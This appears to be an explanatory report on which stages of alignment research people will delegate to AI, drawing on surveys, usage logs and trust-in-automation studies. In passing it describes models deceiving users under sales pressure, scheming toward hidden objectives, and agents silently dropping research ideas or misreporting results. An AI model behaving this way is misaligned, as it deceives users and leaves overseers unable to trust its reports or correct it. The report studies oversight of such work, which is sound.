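# Which stages of alignment research people will trust AI systems to automate

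## What does it mean to hand alignment research to an AI?

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, and how to check whether they do. Much of it deals with faults in language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. A model may agree with a user's mistaken belief instead of correcting it (sycophancy), give dangerous instructions when someone disguises the request well enough (a jailbreak), or assert under pressure something it denies when asked plainly (deception). Researchers try to train such behaviour out of models, build tests that would reveal it, and look inside the models for its causes. Another part of the field studies how people could keep control of future AI systems whose work they can no longer follow.

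AI companies do much of this research, and several plan to have AI systems take on a growing share of it, mainly for speed. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), argues that making a very capable AI safe may take a huge amount of difficult work. Once AI labour speeds up the building of more capable systems, safety work that still depends on people, who are slow and few, could run out of time. Carlsmith also thinks people don't have to work out directly how to align a superintelligence if they can first build an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts. Jan Leike of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, sets the same goal in *Alignment is not solved* (2026), and adds that its makers should be able to trust such a model more than themselves to do the research well. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says it is building an automated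 AI researcher partly in the hope of solving alignment, and *Research acceleration* (2026) schedules that system for March 2028.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten known faults of language models. Each agent cost roughly $4 an hour in model usage, while the team paid human researchers $150 an hour.

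A company could not just ask a capable AI to solve alignment. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, a post by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that the request is too vague, that nobody would know whether the AI was trustworthy, and that people might not be able to tell a good plan from a bad one. The post distinguishes two kinds of automation. An AI can carry out a procedure that people have already worked out, such as generating thousands of test questions to a pattern, or it can take over the research itself, including coming up with the ideas. The author thought that many safety procedures were ready for the first kind but was much more sceptical about the second.

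### The eight stages

Delegation means giving a task to an AI system and using its output, with or without checking it, and it comes in degrees. _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, breaks the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5. At 0, the AI adds nothing. At 2, it speeds up parts of the task while a person directs the work and reviews everything. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request, and the person corrects its course and approves the result. At 5, it does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

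Epoch AI groups the tasks into six phases, which OpenAI has adopted to sort the work its staff give to agents: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Alignment research needs two more. The first is reading the literature. OpenAI's version puts the study of outside work under "analyse", but surveys of scientists cover reading separately, and the AI researchers in Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* named it as an area of its own. The second is a final safety assessment, because alignment work has to end with a judgement about whether a model is safe, whereas a project to make a model faster can end with the faster model. This gives eight stages: read the literature, decide what to work on, design, build, run, analyse, communicate, and assess overall safety. Real projects loop back through them many times.

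### One project from start to finish

A hypothetical project shows what delegation would involve. A team at an AI company notices that its chatbot makes claims to customers when the business deploying it has something to sell, but contradicts those claims when asked a neutral question. The team wants a training method that makes the model less deceptive.

Alignment research starts with *reading* what others have tried. Delegating this means asking an agent for a survey of methods against deception and working from the survey without opening the papers. Someone will discover a made-up reference when they try to look it up, but probably nobody will notice if the agent leaves out the one paper reporting that the team's idea had been tried and had failed.

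Then the team *decides* whether to spend the next two months on deception or sycophancy, and which of a dozen ideas gets the computing time. An agent could rank the ideas and leave the choice to a person. It could also choose by itself, and drop an idea after two bad results before anyone on the team had heard of it.

The team decides to reward the model whenever its answer under sales pressure matches its answer to the neutral question. To *design* the experiment, someone has to choose the kinds of pressure, the honesty tests that will measure success, and the models to compare against. If the same agent designs the method and the tests, it may overlook the same thing in both.

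*Building* means writing the training code and a few thousand practice conversations. *Running* means starting the training, watching it, restarting it when a machine fails, and running the tests on the finished model. Delegation feels most natural at these stages because crashes are easy to notice. But a program that runs can still be wrong. For example, the scoring code might count a refusal to answer as an honest answer.

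That mistake would surface, if at all, when the team *analyses* the results. The honesty score has risen from 40 to 70 out of 100. This may be because the model deceives less, because it has learned to decline awkward questions, or because it responds to a quirk in the tests' wording that real conversations lack. Delegating the analysis means having an agent read the transcripts and accepting its account of them.

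Someone writes up the work to *communicate* it. The writer can slip within a sentence from "the method raises scores on two honesty tests" to "the method reduces deception," which is a different claim. The managers who decide about the next model may read only that sentence.

Months later the company has trained its next model with the method and must *assess its overall safety*. Somebody has to weigh the deception result with a hundred others and judge how likely the model is to be safe. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the ideal outcome as a calibrated probability that the model is not scheming, which it defines as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Calibrated means that if assessors give many models a 95% chance of not scheming, about 95% of those models are not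 scheming. Delegating this stage means letting AI agents weigh the evidence about another AI, quite possibly their own successor. In the programme the paper sketches, a model that passes then helps assess the next one.

AI agents have already done much of this kind of work in a trial by Chen and colleagues, which included deception among its ten faults. The agents surveyed the literature, proposed training methods, wrote and ran the code, and decided what to try next. People chose the faults, the tests and the rules. The trial did not require a verdict on whether any model was safe to release.

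### How well people can check each kind of work

Bowkis and colleagues, building on a distinction of Leike's, sort research tasks by how clearly success can be told from failure. A crisp task, such as a mathematical proof, has clear success criteria on which experts agree. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and competent experts may disagree about the result, as they do about what a research paper implies. Fuzziness alone need not be a great obstacle. Most people can recognise a picture of a bus, though they could not define what makes it one. The difficult tasks are the hard-to-supervise fuzzy ones, where human judgement of the output is systematically flawed, so a second reviewer is likely to repeat the first one's mistake. One example is deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about scheming in another.

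All eight stages require some fuzzy judgements, even building and running, which consist mostly of crisp tasks. For example, a piece of code may depend on a judgement about whether a refusal counts as honest. Deciding and assessing overall safety consist mostly of fuzzy tasks.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike writes that decisions of "taste", such as which result is worth pursuing, take up only a very small fraction of alignment researchers' time, so automating the engineering alone would let them do far more. But time is a poor measure of importance. The invented team might choose its honesty tests in an afternoon, and that choice would limit what two months of work could show. Bowkis and colleagues give such judgements much more weight, and fear that AI-generated research could contain serious errors that human reviewers miss. Carlsmith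 expects the answer to vary within the field, because much alignment research looks like ordinary experimental science, which people have a decent record of evaluating, while the more conceptual work is checked mainly by people thinking about it.

Part of the difficulty is that nobody can measure alignment directly. To do so, a company would have to give a powerful model real chances to cause serious harm and see what it did. Researchers use alignment proxies instead: measurable things, such as the score on an honesty test, that stand in for alignment. Chen and colleagues converted each test score into the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

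closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

Suppose a team's model improves from 40 to 70 on a test where 100 is a perfect score. The model has closed 30 points of a 60-point gap, or half of it.

A single number like this is easy to raise for the wrong reasons, so Chen and colleagues took several precautions. They scored each method on three to five tests and combined the results with a geometric mean, which is zero if even one test shows no improvement. They kept a held-out benchmark, which the agents never saw, to check whether methods worked beyond the tests the agents were trying to improve on. They also ran behavioural audits, in which another AI system stages conversations meant to provoke the bad behaviour. Leike calls audits of this general kind the best alignment metric to date, though "very imperfect". These precautions make a proxy harder to satisfy by accident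 or by cheating, but someone still has to judge what a good score implies about the model's behaviour after release.

### Trust and reliance

Researchers who studied pilots, ships' crews and factory operators developed a vocabulary for delegation to machines well before language models existed. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and that someone has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, which in research means acting on a system's output, whatever one's attitude to it. The two often go together, but workload, time pressure and confidence in one's own skill can lead people to rely on a system more or less than they trust it. A researcher with a deadline may use an agent's literature survey while doubting it, and a colleague who trusts an agent's code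 may still write the program by hand because setting up the agent would take longer.

Over-trust is trusting a system more than its reliability on the task warrants, and under-trust (Lee and See's word is "distrust") is trusting it less than that. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call the matching behaviours misuse, which is overreliance on automation, and disuse, which is neglecting or underusing it. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

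Lee and See also use the term "functional specificity" for how closely a person's trust matches the differences between a machine's functions. Someone with low specificity trusts or distrusts the whole system. An alignment researcher may start accepting an agent's interpretations of results because it has written good code for months, even though the code is no evidence about the interpretations. So the question of trust has to be asked separately for each stage of research.

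People's trust in an AI system also doesn't determine whether delegating to it is safe. Safety depends on how often the system errs, whether anyone will notice, and what happens if nobody does. In the deception project, an agent that botches one training run in five is unreliable but fairly safe to use, provided the failures are obvious and require only a restart. The same agent's analysis of the transcripts might be plausible but wrong about why the score rose, and a team that accepted it would be trusting the agent with a task that was unsafe to hand over. People can also distrust work that is safe to use, as when a programmer rewrites agent-written code that has already passed a thorough set of tests.

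### Two questions

Surveys, usage records and experiments on reliance are evidence of which stages of alignment research people will delegate to AI systems. Whether they should delegate a stage depends on how reliable the systems are at it and how well people catch their errors. People over-trust AI systems when they delegate stages they shouldn't, and under-trust them when they don't delegate stages they should.

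Most of the evidence on the first question comes from scientists in general or from the staff of AI companies, and very little comes from alignment researchers as a group. Even the company figures cover a mixed population. OpenAI counts any member of its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Leike's account of his own field is more relevant, but it describes work at a single company, which also makes the AI system in question.

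## Which research tasks do scientists hand to AI?

Scientists have described their use of AI in surveys and interviews, and the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have counted the tasks scientists give those systems. Most of these scientists work in fields such as biology, medicine and physics. But their work has many of the same stages as alignment research, so their habits give some idea of which stages alignment researchers will hand to AI first.

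### What PhD students are comfortable with

In May and June 2025, the publisher Springer Nature asked PhD students how comfortable they were using AI tools such as ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude for five research activities. It recruited them through the website of the journal *Nature*, its other digital products and email. Angelini and Lyrvall (2026), in *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work*, analysed the answers of 3,785 students from 107 countries. About three quarters were in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and the rest in medicine and health. The table combines "very" and "somewhat" comfortable, and does the same for uncomfortable.

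| Activity | Comfortable | Neither, or don't know | Uncomfortable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising literature | 51.5% | 17.3% | 31.2% |
| Tracking literature | 43.1% | 21.9% | 35.0% |
| Writing a research article | 31.0% | 19.0% | 50.0% |
| Designing experiments | 30.5% | 24.3% | 45.2% |
| Collecting and analysing data | 29.5% | 20.6% | 49.9% |

Summarising literature was the only activity for which a majority was comfortable with AI. About three in ten were comfortable with using it for writing, design and data work, and the differences between those activities are too small to rank them. Among students, 32% were very uncomfortable with using AI to write an article, twice the share for summarising literature.

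The questions don't distinguish a student who has AI correct the grammar of an article from one who has it draft the whole text, since both count as writing. They also combine collecting data and analysing it into a single item, though these are separate stages of research. None of the five items covers programming or the choice of what to study.

Averages like these could come from students who all draw the same line between tasks, or from a mixture of enthusiasts and refusers. Angelini and Lyrvall therefore used latent class analysis, a statistical method that looks for hidden groups of people who answer in similar ways. In its standard form, the method assumes that once you know a student's group, the student's answer to one question tells you nothing more about the answers to the others. The probability of any particular set of five answers is then

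P(a₁, …, a₅) = Σₖ πₖ × P(a₁ | k) × … × P(a₅ | k)

where πₖ is the share of students in group k, and P(a₁ | k) is the chance that a member of that group gives answer a₁ to the first question. A computer finds the shares and probabilities that best fit the real answers. Angelini and Lyrvall tried one to five groups and settled on four, using a criterion that rewards a good fit and distinct groups and penalises complexity.

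Angelini and Lyrvall call the largest group, with 44% of the students, "division of labour". Its members tend to accept AI for literature tasks and are less keen on it elsewhere. 60% are comfortable with it for summarising papers, but only 33% for writing. They describe this group as resisting AI in the activities closest to intellectual contribution. That description is a bit strong for experimental design, where 36% of the group are comfortable with AI and 33% are uncomfortable.

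The "status quo" group (34%) dislikes AI for nearly everything. More than 70% of its members are very uncomfortable with using it for writing, design or data work, and nearly half feel the same about literature. Members of the "all-purpose" group (16%) are mostly comfortable with AI throughout. The "undecided" (7%) mainly answered "don't know", which may mean that they had never tried AI for the task in question. (The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

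Both enthusiasts and sceptics are most comfortable using AI for literature review. If alignment researchers feel the same way, this will be the stage they hand over most readily, even though a missing paper is harder to notice than a crashed program.

Many of the uncomfortable students use AI anyway. Only 16% of the sample said they never used it in their PhD research, and 53% used it daily or weekly. Even if every non-user belonged to the "status quo" group, about half of that group would still use AI at least occasionally. Frequent users were less likely to be in that group. Angelini and Lyrvall found no evidence that students in the first two years of a PhD were more open to AI than later ones.

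Angelini and Lyrvall warn that students' comfort may reflect how familiar they are with the tools or how reliable they think they are, as well as what they consider legitimate. They add that a sample of volunteers can't establish how common the four groups are among PhD students in general.

*Who uses AI in research, and for what?* (Chugunova and colleagues, 2026), a German survey of researchers at two large research organisations, covered adoption as well as attitudes. According to Angelini and Lyrvall, it found AI in use across a broad range of research activities, including core creative ones. Legal uncertainty and privacy were among the barriers, and a researcher can run into either without doubting the quality of the output.

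### What scientists tell an interviewer

*Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (Anthropic, 2025) reports on interviews with 125 scientists, including physicists, chemists, chemical engineers and data scientists. Anthropic found them through crowdworker platforms, websites where people do small jobs for pay, though all of them had another main occupation. A system built on Claude conducted the 10- to 15-minute interviews, and another AI tool sorted the transcripts into themes and counted them.

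Concerns about trust and reliability were the main barrier to using AI in 79% of the interviews. Technical limitations came up in 27%. Several scientists complained about checking the AI's output. An information security researcher said that having to confirm every detail "kind of defeats the purpose" of using an agent, and a mathematician found that verification took up all the time the AI had saved. A chemical engineer noticed that the answer changed with the phrasing of the question, and suspected the AI of pandering to its users.

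Anthropic reports that the same scientists mostly used AI for literature review, coding and writing, but uniformly wanted AI that could generate hypotheses and design experiments. Since they wanted a system that does these things well, they may be reluctant to delegate experimental design because they doubt the output. In that case they will delegate more as the systems improve, but better systems may not change much if they think a scientist ought to do this work. The PhD survey doesn't show which reason applies. The interviews point to doubt about the output, but they come from Anthropic, which has an interest in that answer.

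### What scientists ask chatbots to do

Usage logs avoid the problem of what people are willing to admit. OpenAI and Anthropic both published studies of scientists' logs in November 2026.

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million research messages from 1,819 academic scientists who had joined a free ChatGPT plan for researchers. To protect privacy, a program sorted the messages by task, and the team saw only the categories. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages. The Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi (智东西) reports the shares as 28% for reading and learning and 27% for writing and communication (*科学家拿AI干什么*, 2026).

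Scientists also used ChatGPT when deciding what to work on. OpenAI reports that 68% of them used it to explore or develop research ideas. But according to Zhidongxi, a scientist counted after sending only three such messages, and the sample averaged about 320 research messages per person. So most scientists in the programme had tried using ChatGPT this way, but for many of them it could have been less than 1% of their use.

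In about 36% of the messages about ideas, scientists asked ChatGPT to refine an idea they already had, and in 35% they gave it a specific question to work on. In 23%, they asked it to come up with the research question. Liao and colleagues found that scientists who were still exploring directions often asked the AI to propose what to investigate, while those working on a particular question usually supplied it themselves.

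The scientist still picks from the AI's proposals, but someone picking from a list won't consider ideas left off it. Elisabeth Bik, a research integrity consultant, worries that scientists who get their ideas from AI will converge on the same popular topics, Xu Yue of China Science Daily reports in 许 (2026), *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*. Chris Liao, the study's lead author, told reporters that nobody yet knows how many of the AI's ideas end up in papers.

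Liao and colleagues also found that scientists came back to ask for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of requests on average. The rate was 38% for writing, and 34% for research software and for the analysis of evidence and theory. Within a given kind of task, scientists followed up more often on requests that took more scientific expertise.

The follow-up rate of one third doesn't show how often scientists check AI output. Some follow-ups, such as asking for a shorter paragraph, aren't checks, and the study couldn't count checks made outside the chat, such as opening the cited paper or running the code. The finding about expertise is more informative because it suggests that scientists don't treat all output alike. But they may follow up on difficult requests either because they are more careful with them or because the answers are more often visibly bad.

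Xu reports that more than a quarter of the scientists used AI to assess manuscripts. Bik finds this worrying because many journals restrict or forbid it in peer review, though we can't tell from this figure alone how many people broke a rule. Of the tasks in these studies, assessing manuscripts is the closest to the last stage of alignment research, judging whether a body of evidence holds up.

Anthropic's logs show a somewhat different pattern. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers about 207,000 research sessions, all from consumer plans in August and September 2026. It compares the share of sessions for each activity with an estimate of the share of working time researchers spend on it. These are some of the figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026); Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent.

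| Activity | Researchers' time (estimate) | Claude sessions | Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Generating ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Writing took up another 32.0% of Claude sessions, according to a summary on a Korean forum for machine-learning developers, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026). So scientists use Claude for data analysis more than the share of time they spend on it would predict, and for generating ideas much less. In an accompanying survey, 528 scientists ranked generating ideas and hypotheses as the activity most important to research results, followed by data gathering.

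Anthropic offers several explanations for the gap. Gathering data often takes physical work. An idea may emerge during a session that the classifier labels as data analysis. Some scientists prefer to come up with ideas themselves, and some think AI is bad at it. The choice of product also matters. In a separate sample from Claude Science, Anthropic's workbench for scientists, ideas and hypotheses made up 8% of sessions, slightly more than their estimated share of working time.

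Most alignment research doesn't require physical work to gather data. Researchers run models and save the outputs, which an AI agent can also do. If physical work is the main reason scientists don't hand over data gathering, we would expect alignment researchers to delegate more of it than biologists do.

Anthropic also had a language model rate how capable AI is at each research task. Scientists used Claude for the top-rated fifth of tasks about twice as much as the time they spend on those tasks would predict, and Claude Code about four times as much. They hardly used either for the bottom fifth, which contains most of the physical tasks. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that people delegate more where AI is more capable. But these ratings are a poor substitute for measured error rates, and a system can be capable of a task and still get it wrong often enough to matter.

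Google's study, *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), covers a third chatbot, Gemini. It draws on the scientific interactions among 15 million with the chatbot, and on a survey of more than 600 scientists. Nearly half of the respondents used some form of AI every day. Respondents used language models for general analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts, and specialised models, such as those that predict protein structure, for narrower jobs. They estimated that AI saved them almost seven hours a week. They also reported spending substantial time verifying its output, a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, and a shift towards safer questions.

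### Why the answers and the logs differ

Comfort with AI and actual use differ most clearly in writing and data analysis. Fewer than a third of the PhD students were comfortable with using AI for either, yet these are the two largest uses of Claude in research. Some scientists probably use AI for tasks they say they're uncomfortable giving it, but much of the gap could arise without any such inconsistency.

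Survey answers and usage logs can differ even when scientists do what they said they would, because a survey counts people and a log counts activity. Suppose half of a hundred scientists refuse to let AI near their data, and the other half use it for analysis every day. In a survey, 50% would say they were uncomfortable, but data analysis would still be the most common use in the log because the scientists who refuse never appear there.

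The studies are also more than a year apart, and AI systems improved a great deal in between. A student who wouldn't have let the models of May 2025 analyse an experiment might have changed their mind by September 2026. The tasks may differ too. A student asked about "collecting and analysing data" may imagine the AI deciding what the data mean, while a session that a classifier labels as data analysis may just involve fixing the axis on a chart.

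There is also some evidence that people's use of AI doesn't match what they say about it. Many of the students who disliked AI for research used it anyway. In Anthropic's interviews with 1,000 people from the general workforce, 65% said that AI mainly worked with them on tasks and 35% said that it mainly did tasks for them. In the company's usage data, Claude collaborated with users on 47% of tasks and did 49% for them. Anthropic notes that these were different groups of people, and that users may rework the output after the chat ends, so the logs may overstate how much people hand over. Sebastian Porsdam Mann, an ethicist at the University of Copenhagen, described a similar gap in publishing in comments to reporters that Xu relays. He said that most journals allow authors to use AI if they declare it, but few declare it.

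To find out how much of the gap is real, someone would have to ask a group of scientists about each task and then record what the same people do.

Even that wouldn't show how far they trust the AI, because comfort, use and trust are different things. People can use a system they doubt, and a student who is sure that Claude would write a better introduction may still feel that a thesis should be their own work. A log also doesn't show whether a researcher tests every line of Claude's code or runs it without looking at it, although only a researcher who doesn't check is likely to miss a mistake.

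Of the three, trust has the least evidence. The interviews showed that lack of trust is a common complaint but did not measure it for each research task. The follow-up rates in OpenAI's study are closer to a measure of reliance, but they do not capture what scientists do after closing the chat.

Whether this reflects too much trust or too little also depends on how often the AI was right. OpenAI's team couldn't judge that because it never saw the messages or the answers. In its survey of 251 participants in the programme, scientists estimated that writing research software of the same quality would take 2.83 times as long without AI. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, who is sceptical of such estimates, told reporters that people are bad at judging their own productivity and that AI enthusiasts are worse at it. If scientists also overestimate the quality of what they get, they would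 be reporting large gains on work with errors they haven't found. But 45.4% of respondents named the time spent checking and correcting output as a difficulty, so many of them do look for errors.

### Who took part, and who paid

None of the main samples is random, and they are probably biased in different directions. Springer Nature's survey was about doctoral study in general, so liking AI gave students no particular reason to respond. OpenAI's scientists had all signed up for free access to ChatGPT, through a programme that OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* describes as open to researchers at selected institutions. Of those surveyed, 98% expect AI to speed up discovery in their field, which is not very surprising among people who applied for access. Anthropic's 528 survey respondents were mostly active AI users in the life and health sciences.

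Each log also covers only one company's products, so its ranking of tasks shouldn't be read as a ranking for science as a whole. According to Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (2026), OpenAI reported in January 2026 that scientists and engineers used ChatGPT mostly for writing and communication, and that the smallest share used it for analysis and calculations. Ten months later, Anthropic found data analysis at the top of its own list. Scientists may have changed their habits, they may take their data to Claude and their drafts to ChatGPT, or the two companies may categorize the same request differently.

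All three companies sell the products they studied. Two OpenAI employees or affiliates and a paid contractor wrote the ChatGPT study, and OpenAI's *Science* news page lists it on the same day as an expansion of the free programme to 200,000 researchers. This is no reason to think the counts are wrong, and some of the findings, such as the complaints about checking, are unflattering. However, a company can use an unflattering finding to sell a remedy. Anthropic's *The Claude Science product guide* cites the 79% of scientists who named trust as their main barrier, adds that 91% wanted more AI in their research, and presents Claude Science as the answer.

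The companies' interest probably has more effect on which questions get studied. A company has more reason to find out which tasks scientists bring to its chatbot than to publish how often those scientists accept a wrong answer. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that analyses from AI labs often address the lab's own questions. It describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies of Claude use and Anthropic collected the data.

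Surveys can avoid both problems, but they may be less precise. CSTEPS, a research centre at Arizona State University, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 232 science and engineering faculty for *How Are Academic Scientists Using AI in Teaching and Research*. In a sample that size, a result near 50% has a margin of error of at least six percentage points. That's precise enough to tell whether most faculty use AI, but it would be hard to separate tasks with results as close as those for writing, experimental design and data analysis among the PhD students.

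## Why do researchers delegate some tasks and keep others?

Usage logs show which tasks scientists bring to AI, but not why. The reasons matter because some depend on the AI's reliability, such as the time it takes to check the output, while others, such as boredom, don't. Much of the evidence comes from psychology experiments in which members of the public chose between human and machine judgement. Two more recent studies questioned or observed professional researchers and engineers.

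### The cost of checking

Delegating a task saves time only if explaining it and checking the result take less time than doing it. Several scientists told Anthropic's interviewer that checking used up the time they had saved, and Anthropic's own staff consider this when choosing which tasks to delegate. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Survey respondents used Claude in 59% of their daily work on average, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work to it.

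The interviewees tended to hand over tasks whose results they could check quickly. One praised Claude for anything "where validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". They also delegated self-contained pieces of a project, and work where a mistake would do little harm, such as throwaway research code. They kept high-level planning, and design decisions that required "taste" or knowledge of the organisation. One engineer didn't use Claude for tasks that would take less than ten minutes.

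The 0–20% figure is rough. Anthropic notes that some people may have taken "fully delegate" to mean no checking at all, and others to mean light checking. The questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, uses answer bands 20 percentage points wide, so someone who delegates nothing falls into the same band as someone who delegates a sixth of their work. The answers weren't anonymous, and the best models available to staff were Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, now well out of date. In a later Anthropic survey of roughly 9,700 Claude users, about 33% said AI could handle 30–60% of their tasks, 14% said 60–90%, and around 4% said all of them, according to The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work*. The two surveys don't establish a trend, because the customers were saying what AI could do and the staff were saying what they would hand over.

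A simple cost model shows why the staff's rules of thumb make sense. It is an illustration with invented numbers:

expected cost of delegating = instruction time + checking time + e × d × redo time + e × (1 − d) × loss

Here e is the chance that the AI gets the task wrong, and d is the chance that checking catches an error. The loss is the number of hours of work an uncaught error adds later. Suppose a task takes 4 hours to do by hand, 0.25 hours to explain to an AI, and 0.5 hours to check once the AI has done it. The AI gets it wrong 30% of the time. A caught error means doing the task by hand after all, and an uncaught one adds 20 hours of work.

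| Chance of catching an error | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| d = 0.9 | 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 × 4 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 20 | 2.43 hours |
| d = 0.4 | 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 4 + 0.3 × 0.6 × 20 | 4.83 hours |

Delegating saves over an hour and a half if the researcher catches 90% of errors, and wastes 50 minutes if they catch 40%. The break-even point is about 57%. Someone who believes they catch 90% but actually catches 40% will wrongly delegate the task, and may keep doing so because they miss the errors that would correct their belief.

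Changing the other numbers reproduces what the staff described. If an uncaught error wastes only 2 hours, delegating without a check takes 0.25 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.85 hours on average, so it is reasonable to send throwaway code straight to Claude. With the 20-hour loss and d = 0.9, delegation no longer saves time once checking takes more than about two hours.

In the model, people make no mistakes. If a researcher working alone makes an uncaught error 10% of the time, doing the task by hand takes an average of 4 + 0.1 × 20 = 6 hours. Delegating it then takes about 5.1 hours on average even with d = 0.4, including mistakes in the redone work. So a researcher who ignores their own errors when comparing themselves with the AI will keep tasks they should delegate.

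The quantity d is probably the hardest in the model to learn from experience. A security engineer at Anthropic recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", meaning that only someone with experience would have seen the problem. Staff disagreed about how to respond. Some used Claude mainly for work they knew well, where they could judge the output, and others used it mainly outside their expertise, where it saved them the most time. Some also worried that delegating would erode the skills they needed for checking.

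### Tasks that seem subjective

People also judge whether a task is one a machine can do. *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo, Lehmann and Bos, 2019) found that people trust and rely on algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective. It reports four online experiments on more than 1,400 people and two field studies that reached over 56,000.

A task can seem more or less subjective depending on how it is described, even when the algorithm stays the same. Boston University summarises a test of two Facebook adverts for dating advice from an algorithm. One mentioned only the advice, and the other added that objective, quantifiable data was the best way to choose whom to date. More people clicked on the second, although the extra wording gave no evidence that this particular algorithm was any good. Clicking on an advert is a much smaller commitment than relying on the advice, however.

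Castelo and colleagues also found that people used algorithms more for subjective tasks when the algorithms seemed to understand emotion more like humans do. Chatbots converse much as people do, so people may be less reluctant to use them for such tasks than to use a statistical formula.

A task can seem objective and still be fuzzy, in the sense that competent experts may disagree about the answer. Choosing between two research directions is fuzzy and seems subjective. Deciding what a rise in an honesty score means is also fuzzy, but it can seem objective because the score is a number. A researcher who is wary only of tasks that seem subjective might reject an agent's advice on which direction to choose but accept its interpretation of the score.

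Other experiments don't show the same reluctance. In Antoniou's *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (2025), participants evaluated answers to objective and subjective economic questions, with varying information about whether a person or an algorithm had written them. The participants did not systematically favour the human answers. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 participants and found a small average aversion to AI, with a Cohen's d of −0.21. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. They say the aversion depends strongly on context and is changing rapidly.

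Beliefs about AI's ability may explain some of the variation. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), another meta-analysis, covers more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. According to a summary by MIT Sloan, people preferred AI when they considered it more capable than humans and the task did not call for personalisation, as in forecasting a product's sales. Most research tasks don't need personalisation either. If the result carries over, researchers would tend to delegate the tasks they believe AI is better at, whether or not they are right.

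### Support or replacement

Longoni and Bonezzi (2019), in *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence*, studied why patients resist care from AI. Many worried that a machine would overlook what was unique about them, and people who saw themselves as more unusual resisted more. The resistance disappeared when the AI only supported a human professional's decision, or when people were choosing care for someone else. In a reply to critics, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) clarified that patients weigh their resistance against other considerations, so a large enough advantage in accuracy could outweigh it.

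Angelini and Lyrvall see a parallel in Springer Nature's survey of PhD students, who were more comfortable using AI to summarise papers than to design experiments. Students may feel that AI supports them when it summarises a paper but replaces them when it designs an experiment. The survey didn't measure how they saw the AI's role or how subjective they found each task, so it can't show whether either explains the difference.

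*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found in three forecasting studies that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. But keeping a person in charge improves the result only if that person can tell good output from bad. A researcher who approves one of an agent's three proposed experiments may feel comfortable because they formally made the decision, even if they can't tell whether a better experiment was left out.

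### Seeing the AI make a mistake

Algorithm aversion means preferring human judgement to an algorithm that does at least as well. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) showed that it can arise from seeing how an algorithm performs. In the first of five studies, 361 people predicted how successful MBA students had been, using information from the students' applications. A statistical model did the same task. Some participants first saw 15 of the model's predictions alongside the true results, some made 15 predictions and saw how they had done, some did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine their bonus for ten more students.

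Participants who had seen the model perform chose it less often, although it was the better forecaster. The result held when people chose between the model and another participant, and in a task about airline traffic, in which people made nearly twice as much error as the model. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both the model's and a human's forecasts saw that the model's were more accurate.

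One can calculate the phi coefficient from the published test statistics. It is 0 when two yes-or-no variables are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. Across the four studies that varied whether people saw the model, phi ranges from 0.12 to 0.38 when people who had seen both forecasters are compared with people who had not seen the model. If the first group is limited to people who had seen the model win, the range falls to 0.09 to 0.29, and the difference in the smaller of the two airline studies could have been due to chance.

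Some loss of confidence was reasonable. In the larger airline study, participants with no experience of the task expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 US states exactly right, but it got only 6 right. But people judged the two forecasters by different standards. Seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in it in all four studies, while seeing the human's larger errors lowered confidence in the human in only one.

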